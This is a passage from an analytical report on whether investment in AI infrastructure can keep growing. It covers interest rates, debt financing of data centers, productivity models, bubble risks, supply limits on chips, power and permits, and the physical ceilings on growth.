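Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar loses value quickly if growth means more of what people already have. If growth brings new goods, such as cures for diseases that no amount of money can treat today, a dollar might be worth as much in a rich future as it is now, and savers would not need 31% interest to part with it. Chow and colleagues consider new goods among their extensions and still find that expected growth raises rates. The size of the increase is far less certain than the rule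 suggests.

### How much societies have invested before

Past investment shares are a cruder guide than theory, but they show how much investment people have tolerated. The table shows how long AI spending, starting at 2.4% of US output, would take to reach several of those shares if it grew by 44% a year, the increase the Wachters estimate for 2027.

| Episode | Share of output | Years to reach it if output grows 3% a year | Years to reach it if output grows 30% a year |
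|---|---|---|---|
| US telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 1.1% (average) | Already passed | Already passed |
| US railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.2% (average) | Already passed | Already passed |
| US housing, 2005 | 6.6% (peak) | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| US military spending, Second World War | About 40% (peak) | 8.4 | 27.5 |
| All investment in China, early 2010s | About 47% (peak) | 8.9 | 29.1 |

The two largest shares are poor precedents for private AI spending. The American war effort relied on heavy taxes, rationing and bond drives, and people expected it to end. China's 47% covered all investment in the country, including roads, apartments and factories, so AI could take that much only by displacing all other investment. The housing peak is closer to what private lenders will do on their own, but those lenders had houses as collateral, and houses last far longer than chips. If economic growth did not accelerate,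 AI spending would reach even the wartime share in less than nine years.

### The cost of the American buildout

The most detailed estimate of what lenders will have to finance comes from *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September 2026 paper by the Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. The paper starts from a data-center campus that draws 200 megawatts. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. A gigawatt, five times as much, therefore costs about $41 billion.

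He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts of new US capacity by 2032, more than three times the 57 gigawatts now installed, and a further 118 gigawatts later. Building the first 183 gigawatts and starting work on the later projects requires $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. According to EconoTimes, the estimate excludes another 227 gigawatts, about 43% of the pipeline, that he assumes developers will never finish.

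At 3.63% of GDP, the AI buildout would be the largest infrastructure boom in American history, well ahead of the railroads, but this ranking is uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put telecom at 0.8% of GDP and highways at 1.6%, while the September version puts both at a little over 1%. In October he told Brookings that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI equivalent is computing equipment, which makes up about two thirds of the buildout's cost. Without it, the buildout would average roughly 1.2% of GDP, about half the railroads' share.

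To earn a 10% return, the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, or roughly 9% of GDP, according to *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with the current sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, which total about $100 billion a year and would have to grow by some 80% a year to reach that level (Schneider, 2026, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*).

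The margin for error is small. A 10% return on $10.3 trillion is about $1 trillion a year, and if costs stayed the same, revenue 28% below the target would eliminate it. Unless the economy speeds up, most of that 9% of GDP will have to come from money customers now spend on wages and other inputs.

### From cash flow to outside finance

Until recently the large technology companies paid for their data centers out of profits. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the capital spending of the five largest will exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, for the first time. The rest must come from outside. Morgan Stanley estimates that data centers will need $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside investors.

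About 40% of that sum would be debt. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market, would supply about $800 billion, ordinary corporate bonds $200 billion and securities backed by data center income $150 billion. The technology companies tend to buy the chips with their own money and leave buildings and power to outside lenders. Debt therefore often covers 70% to 80% of the buildings' value, even when the company renting them reports little borrowing.

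Meta's Hyperion campus is an example of such a deal. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The two companies put the project into a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own the site. In October 2025 this vehicle borrowed $27 billion towards the total cost of $30 billion. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, 2 gigawatts of data center capacity, including computing equipment, would cost about $82 billion, so the $30 billion can cover little beyond buildings and power.

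Meta will rent the campus on five successive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any of them, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. Lenders get something close to a 20-year commitment from Meta, yet accounting rules let it keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet. The debt yields 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion in interest. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted the extra cost to protect its credit rating and its high share price, since investors value it as a software company and not as a landlord. Across the industry, the rating agency Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of them off balance sheet.

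Outside finance raises the limit on spending, because pension funds and insurers hold far more money than five companies earn in profit each year. It also makes that limit less stable. When debt covers 90% of a project, a 10% fall in its value wipes out the owners' stake. Lenders then stop lending for the next project, regardless of what the technology can do by then.

### What the companies' investment implies

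Wachter and Wachter take the spending as given and ask how much more productive AI would have to be to justify it.

A profit-seeking company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough each year to cover the return its investors require plus depreciation. In their model, that gives

desired capital = productivity × [α ÷ (required return + depreciation)]^(1/(1 − α)),

where α, capital's share of income, is one third. They set the required return on AI at 15% and depreciation at 25%, so a dollar of AI equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. As long as the required return does not change, a doubling of productivity doubles the capital a company wants.

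Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that just replaced worn-out equipment, their stock was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion in all. Suppose that productivity is multiplied by m at the start. The companies replace a year's wear, enlarge the stock to 620 × m, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

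2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m]

The solution implies that managers are either willing to lose money or behaving as if the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive.

The Wachters then suppose that two more jumps of the same size could follow, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. That gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | AI's share of output | Total GDP gain from AI by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
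|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The singularity scenario, despite its name, stays far below explosive growth. Its gain of 58% over seven years is 6.8% a year on top of ordinary growth. If AI spending were capped at a fixed share of output, that gain would let spending grow at 44% a year for about 15 months longer.

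In the last column, investment in the moderate scenario falls to well under half of its 2027 level, even though AI has raised productivity exactly as much as managers now expect. Once companies have the equipment they want, they only need to replace it. A steep drop in spending would therefore not prove that the boom had been a mistake. Investment settles close to its 2027 level with one further jump, and much higher only with two.

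The Wachters use share prices for the years after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are about 1% of share prices. If investors want a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In the model, that growth corresponds to a 4% chance of another jump each year.

### When capital is not free

The first step of this argument assumes that investors around the world will supply any amount of money at the same 15%. The 2.7 therefore measures what managers must believe if finance is no obstacle. It can't be used as evidence that investors will supply the money, because that is part of what is in dispute.

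The Wachters drop the assumption later in the paper, when they calculate how the scenarios would affect returns. If people are moderately averse to risk, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point in the long run, while the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, rises by about three points. Uncertainty explains the difference. People who may or may not become rich save as a precaution, which holds the safe rate down. AI shares pay the most in futures where everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters least, so investors want a discount to hold them.

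By the formula for desired capital, companies would want 12% less capital if the required return rose from 15% to about 18.7%, and 40% less if savers foresaw explosive growth and the required return rose to 31%. At a 31% required return, productivity would have to rise about 4.5-fold, instead of 2.7-fold, to justify the spending already planned. Higher financing costs would therefore shrink the boom considerably but not end it, provided that AI had become that productive.

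The formula also helps explain why builders have paid so little attention to rising interest rates. Brown reported in September that borrowing costs were surging after recent rate increases, with long-term yields historically high. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that builders were "so gung-ho" that this would not deter much development. For a company whose chips lose a quarter of their value every year, interest is the smaller part of the cost. Raising the required return by one percentage point reduces the AI capital the company wants by about 4%. For the rest of the economy, where the Wachters assume a 5% return and 7% depreciation, the same increase reduces desired capital by 11%.

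Higher interest rates would therefore reduce investment in houses, factories and shops before they reduced investment in data centers. In the short run, this would let AI's share of output rise even if households saved no more than before. It would probably also provoke political resistance, because data centers would be competing for loans with people who want mortgages or car loans and with the US government, which borrows about $2 trillion a year.

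### The builders' accounts in late 2026

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gives the clearest view so far of how an AI developer covers its costs. According to Fortune, the company made an operating profit in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and not money spent.

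The $895 billion of future commitments matters more. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue grew by 80% a year, the pace Van Nieuwerburgh says the industry needs, Anthropic would take in that much in less than four years, though it also has to pay salaries and other costs. Lenders to its suppliers are relying on growth that has not happened yet.

Its suppliers have made large promises too. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capex exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Both remain very profitable and could borrow for years, but every further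 increase in their spending now depends on whether others will lend to them.

So far lenders have been willing to lend, at a price. In *Financing the AI boom*, published in January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), staff economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that share prices had come to reflect much higher expectations than debt prices did. They still rated the risks to financial stability as moderate, provided that AI firms met high earnings expectations. Shareholders and lenders could agree that the outcome is very uncertain and still price it differently, because a shareholder's gains have no limit if AI succeeds, while a lender gets back at most the promised sum and so thinks mainly about failure.

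### Bubble or underinvestment

The case for a bubble rests partly on the speed of the boom. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects capital spending on data centers to rise from 0.6% of US GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, according to 鲍's *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最，警惕“次贷危机式”逆转冲击*. That is an increase of 2.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for housing investment between the mid-1990s and 2005, and at its fastest AI's share is rising nearly twice as quickly as housing's did. Slok warns that AI spending could fall as fast as it rose. Housing investment fell by 3.2 points of GDP between early 2006 and the end of 2008, which helped cause a deep recession.

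The comparison with housing probably overstates the danger to American output. Builders put up houses with local labor and materials, but most data center equipment is imported, so foreign suppliers would share the loss. The financing looks more like that of the housing boom. Van Nieuwerburgh compares it to the opaque mortgage vehicles of that time and expects oversupply and a collapse in prices "sooner or later", as in every property cycle, though he does not say that distress is imminent. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also considers the stock market "bubbly" and the financing fragile, but finds it hard to assess how much damage an unwinding would do.

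Judge argues in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* that the revenue is speculative, while the debt is due regardless. The companies also depend on one another. A chip designer's sales rely on the cloud companies, which rely on a few AI developers, which rely on investors. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) accepts that AI is powerful and questions only whether companies can make money from it. That distinction matters to lenders, because the railroads transformed the American economy and still ruined many of the people who financed them.

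Competition for a winner-take-all market could also lead companies to overinvest, as Golub noted in his review of GATE. The Wachters tested this by assuming that every company expects to be the sole survivor. Even then, managers would have to expect productivity to jump at least 2.0-fold at Amazon, the lowest of the five companies, and 6.1-fold at Oracle, so rivalry alone does not explain the boom.

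On the opposite view, companies still invest too little. GATE's result suggests this, and so do some executives' own predictions. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would add about $52 trillion a year to output, if read as 300 million extra workers who each produce as much as today's average cognitive worker. The Wachters calculate that to produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow 22-fold from its 2027 size, one jump beyond their singularity scenario. Anyone certain of that growth would be spending far more than $1 trillion a year. A company with few rivals may also invest less because it earns more by keeping capacity scarce.

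Executives' predictions are weak evidence about the right amount of investment, because their own companies do not fully act on them. Revenue is better evidence, and on the whole it supports the builders' spending. Anthropic's revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year, while the financing of the whole buildout assumes growth of 80% a year, or about 16% a quarter. But Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47% between the second and third quarters. Another slowdown of the same proportion would bring it to 15%, just below the assumed rate.

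AI may be worth more to the world than the world spends on it, while the companies that build it capture too little of that value to repay their lenders. In that case, private funding would run out well before society had any reason to stop spending on AI.

### What governments could add

A government could keep paying at that point, because it can tax people who would never buy a data center bond and can survive a bad decade that would bankrupt a company. It could also leave construction to private firms and guarantee their loans, which would bring the required return down towards the rate on its own bonds. In the Wachters' formula, lowering the required return from 15% to 5% raises desired capital by 54%, but taxpayers would have to cover the losses on the guaranteed loans.

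Borrowing the whole $10.3 trillion would raise US government debt from about 120% of GDP to about 153%. The Wachters calculate that two extra percentage points of growth for 30 years would leave the debt ratio about 45% lower than otherwise, which would turn 153% into 84%. But under the Ramsey rule with a factor of 1, two more points of expected growth also add two points to the interest rate, which cancels the benefit on any debt issued at the higher rate. The government would gain only if it borrowed for the long term before lenders came to expect the growth, and it would still owe the debt if the growth never came.

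Spending at wartime shares of output also required public consent, which AI does not have at present. Schneider reports that some localities are increasingly reluctant to host data centers, that Federal Reserve officials are considering whether the construction boom adds to inflation, and that some AI executives have suggested a slower pace. A government that responded to these worries would lower the limit on AI spending. Rivalry with China could change the politics quickly, as rivalry with the Soviet Union did for Apollo. Even then, the government would have to compete with private companies for the same chips, transformers and building crews, and where those are scarce, its spending would first raise their prices.

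## Whether chips, power and construction could keep up with the money

Companies can double their AI budgets much faster than chipmakers can build new factories, which takes years. Until those factories open, much of the extra money only raises chip prices.

Suppose builders spend $600 billion a year on AI, and a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $41 billion including chips, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates. They can buy 14.6 gigawatts a year. If they spend another $300 billion a year but suppliers cannot deliver more, they get the same 14.6 gigawatts at about $62 billion each. If suppliers can deliver a fifth more, builders get an extra 2.9 gigawatts, compared with the 7.3 gigawatts that $300 billion would have bought at the old price. The rest of the money goes to suppliers as higher profits and wages.

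### Where an extra $300 billion would go

At the old price, about $205 billion of the $300 billion would pay for computing equipment, $80 billion for buildings and $15 billion for power infrastructure. The 7.3 gigawatts is slightly more power than the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power station in the United States, can produce. Developers who had to build their own power plants would probably pay much more than $15 billion. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power AI chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030.

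The same 7.3 gigawatts could run about 4.3 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, made one to two million that year. To make more, TSMC needs equipment that comes largely from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing the equipment and reducing the share of faulty chips brings the wait to about two years.

A shortage of cheap parts can also delay a data center. Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers make up less than 10% of a data center's cost, according to Futurism's *Cancel Culture*, but it cannot open without them, however much the builder spends on chips.

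High prices encourage suppliers to expand, but expanding is risky. A company that orders a chip factory in late 2026 has to guess how many chips customers will want in 2031. Suppliers who remember earlier booms may prefer to make high profits for a few years without expanding than to risk opening a factory in a slump.

### Longer waits and investment in stages

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead time, the time between planning a project and using it, grows as a single AI lab invests more in compute.

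| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

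Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI argued that this would soon slow the growth of compute, because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once when a wrong guess about the returns would cost too much. They are more likely to increase spending about tenfold, wait to see what the resulting AI systems earn, and then decide whether to continue. Longer lead times make each wait longer.

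OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Most of the five-year delay comes from waiting for results. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, which lengthens the lead time by only about 1.8 years. If the lab ordered each expansion without waiting for the previous one, the trillion-dollar date would slip to about 2032. If every 2.2-fold step has to wait for the one before it, the date slips to 2035. Steps then take one year at first and two years once the stock has grown tenfold, so all the steps together take about ten years.

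Epoch AI gave several reasons why the delay might be shorter. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for finished products. Builders can apply for permits before they have funding and can sometimes build much faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, while most projects of that size take one to two years. AI might also help design and build the next facilities. If a tenfold increase added only four months to the lead time, the same calculation would give a trillion-dollar stock by mid-2032.

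The largest training runs also might not be affected immediately if growth in total compute slows. Epoch AI thought labs could increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses.

### Construction in 2026

The slowdown has not started yet. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The industry's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, had grown 4.6-fold.

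Supply responded far better than GATE would have predicted. Under GATE's default settings, expanding the world's stock of compute 2.6-fold in one year would cost about 24 times the normal price. Some of the actual growth came from better chips, which GATE models separately, but prices have risen far less than that.

Chipmakers could increase supply partly by turning existing factories over to AI. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the compute it shipped doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s. That quarter's shipments provided at least as much compute as all the H100s TSMC made in 2024.

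By Dean's figures, doubling AI chip production every year would take up about 40% of TSMC's most advanced capacity by 2027. After that, the industry would need new factories to keep growing, and these have the longest lead time of all. The delay Epoch AI predicted may therefore begin in 2028 or later.

The other reason is that companies ordered more capacity without waiting for results. Anthropic made its $895 billion of commitments long before anyone could know what most of that capacity would earn. Rising revenue also gave investors some evidence within months, because a developer can sell access to its existing models while it builds the next data center.

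Construction has gone less smoothly than chip production. More than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due to open in 2025 ran late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In April 2026, news outlets began reporting that half of the American data center capacity due that year would be late or canceled. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual projects through their filings, disputed this in June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

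SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 largest US states was already under construction by November 2026. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 50 gigawatts would cost about $2 trillion, well above the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend in 2027. Part of the gap is because some of the new capacity will hold cheaper equipment for ordinary computing, and builders have already paid for some of the rest. But some buildings may also stand partly empty while their owners wait for chips or money.

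### Permits and local opposition

Construction also needs permission, which has become harder to get. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most US states had moved to pause new data centers, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. Residents object to the centers' noise, their use of water and electricity, and the cost of new infrastructure. By the day after the November elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, 46 of them in favor of tighter controls (Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

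Opponents blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Stan (2026), *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*) and 45 worth $68 billion in the second (TechSpot (2026), *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*). The firm Relae, which counts only projects that were stopped, found 16 worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*).

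Local pauses have held back little capacity, however. SemiAnalysis checked about 21 gigawatts of projects in areas with a local pause and found that only about 2.3 gigawatts were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most pauses cover a different site, affect a permit the project already has, or expire before the developer needs approval. Boise, for example, had no applications for very large data centers when it adopted its pause in November.

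State governments can do much more. Texas began auditing requests for grid connections in August 2026 and then, on September 21, stopped issuing environmental permits for data centers. The halt in permits affects the many developers who planned to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, which requires an air permit. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028.

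The November elections probably made the Texas pause longer. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race, promised to stop all approvals until the state passes new laws. If the pause continues until the legislative session ends in May 2027, it will have lasted about eight months. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Thomas expects delays and new rules, not permanent bans, and considers the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction less at risk.

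SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 gigawatts in 2027 and 62 in 2028. If all the Texas projects due in 2028 slipped by a year, the country would still add about 44 gigawatts in 2028. Before the elections, Barkin and colleagues calculated that about 30 gigawatts would be exposed to a pause if pause supporters won in every state where one was running. If all of that slipped, the country would add only about 32 gigawatts in 2028, less than in 2027. Politics could therefore stop American construction from growing for a year or so, even if money and chips were plentiful.

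### Power, chips and data up to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI analyzed whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Supply available for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
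| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Tokens are the small pieces into which developers divide text and other data. Some steps of training have to follow others, so extra chips eventually stop making a run faster.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be possible. Power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. Such a run would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of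 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's estimate of the power available for a single training run now looks too low. Epoch expected US data center capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts in 2024 to 90 in 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 of those, and the leading AI company could devote about 26% of the remaining 30, or 8 gigawatts, to one run. But Van Nieuwerburgh counts 57 gigawatts already installed, and the 38 expected in 2027 would bring the total to 95, passing Epoch's 2030 figure three years early. If the 62 gigawatts planned for 2028 also arrived on time, the same calculation would give about 25 gigawatts for a single run. If only half arrived on time, it would give about 17.

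Supplying that much electricity would still be difficult. Data centers typically use 40% to 60% of their rated capacity. At 60%, the additions planned for 2028 would draw about 37 gigawatts, or 8% of average US power generation in 2023.

Limits on training data constrain spending less than the table suggests. A company that runs short of text can still spend on experiments, reinforcement learning or running finished models for customers. All these uses need chips and power, so those two constraints apply to almost the whole AI budget.

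### More capability for each dollar

Even if spending stopped growing, the same money would buy more capable AI each year. Roodman and Bye estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, an OpenAI model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

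Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A budget frozen for three years would buy about 2,200 times as much work at today's level of performance if prices fell 13-fold a year, and about 100 times as much if they fell 4.7-fold a year.

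*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also finds that the cost of running the best available models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers use cheaper computing to run larger models for longer. A company that wants the best AI therefore spends more every year, even though last year's AI gets cheaper.

Benchmark prices also leave out some of the costs of useful work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that customers pay for repeated attempts and for people to check the results, and these costs probably fall more slowly. Another noted that investors subsidize current prices when AI companies sell at a loss.

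AI capabilities could therefore keep improving under a spending limit, though the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that progress would probably be slower. The 13-fold figure applies to the cost of using existing abilities, not to the training runs and experiments needed to develop new ones. Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost compute, especially if AI finds them.

### Robots that build factories

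AI could also ease the physical limits directly, by operating the machines that build chips, power plants and more machines. Forethought's researchers thought the chip production loop, which depends on such machines, was more likely to accelerate than any other loop. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy with these machines could grow, assuming that AI can do any job a person can do remotely, including controlling robots, but that nobody invents anything else.

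Robots would be cheap compared with the labor they replace. One that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Quickly expanding all the industries behind the robot together would be harder, since making robots takes steel, making steel takes electricity, and building power plants takes steel and robots.

Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the buildings and equipment each one uses. He used them to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if machines did all the work. With nearly everything reinvested, physical output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen this to somewhat under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

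The United States now consumes about four fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. It would have reason to invest far more if machines could staff new factories.

Such growth would change the limit on AI spending more than any other forecast growth rate discussed so far. If output doubled every year, AI spending could too without taking a larger share of output. If output doubled every two years, AI spending that started at 2.4% of output and doubled every year would take nearly 11 years to equal total output, compared with less than six years in an economy growing by 3% a year.

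The start would be slower because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools needed to make them would be scarce. Investors would bid against each other for equipment and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise at first. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two years to double again. For several years, AI companies would therefore face stronger competition for power and building crews than they do now.

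Binder also considers whether some tasks will always need people. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That much growth would greatly change any forecast of AI spending, though the estimate assumes that workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it.

Binder's weakest assumption is that the robots will work as well as the people they replace. He acknowledges that current AI is not close to doing all remote work, and physical skills may take longer. The tables describe factories with experienced human staff, so the economy would grow more slowly if robots broke down often or needed supervision. Binder doubts that governments could stop the expansion, but permits could delay it, and a delay of even a few years would matter to an industry whose spending doubles every year.

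### How far away the physical limits are

Minerals are unlikely to stop growth soon. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on total output. Oil is an exception, since Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels could run on solar and nuclear power, but at today's costs its output would take closer to two years to double.

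Land limits solar power. Solar farms produce very roughly 10 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. Farms covering 1% of the world's land would supply about 15 terawatts (15,000 gigawatts), somewhat less than the energy people use now. Nuclear power needs far less land, but it adds heat to the planet, whereas solar panels mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

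Waste heat therefore sets a more distant limit. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Adding 1% to that, or 1,200 terawatts, would heat the planet about as strongly as all human influences on the climate do today. Suppose that AI now uses 50 gigawatts worldwide. The number of doublings before AI alone produces that much heat is

log₂(1,200,000 gigawatts ÷ 50 gigawatts) = log₂(24,000) ≈ 14.6.

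AI's power use would reach this limit in about 2041 if it doubled every year, or in the mid-2050s if it doubled every two years. An error of a factor of two in the starting figure would move these dates by only one or two years, respectively. Other limits are much closer. After little more than three doublings, AI would use as much electricity as all American power plants produced in 2023.

Compute could grow further than power use. The energy efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28% a year from 2010 to 2024. If that continued for 14.6 years, each watt would do about 36 times as much computing, and total compute would rise almost 900,000-fold before waste heat reached the limit.

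Google, SpaceX and other companies have proposed moving some computing into orbit. Solar panels there can stay in sunlight almost all the time and produce several times as much energy as the same panels on the ground. They also need no land, and the chips' heat escapes into space instead of warming the Earth. But a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate all its heat. A gigawatt of chips would need more than three square kilometers of solar panels and more than one square kilometer of radiators at room temperature. Companies would have to launch all of this and replace the chips every few years.

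In the long run, space offers far more energy than the Earth. The Sun's total output is about 53 doublings above the 50 gigawatts assumed here, while the waste heat limit on Earth is 14.6 doublings above it. But orbital data centers would still need chips from factories on the ground, so they would not shorten the longest lead time in the supply chain.
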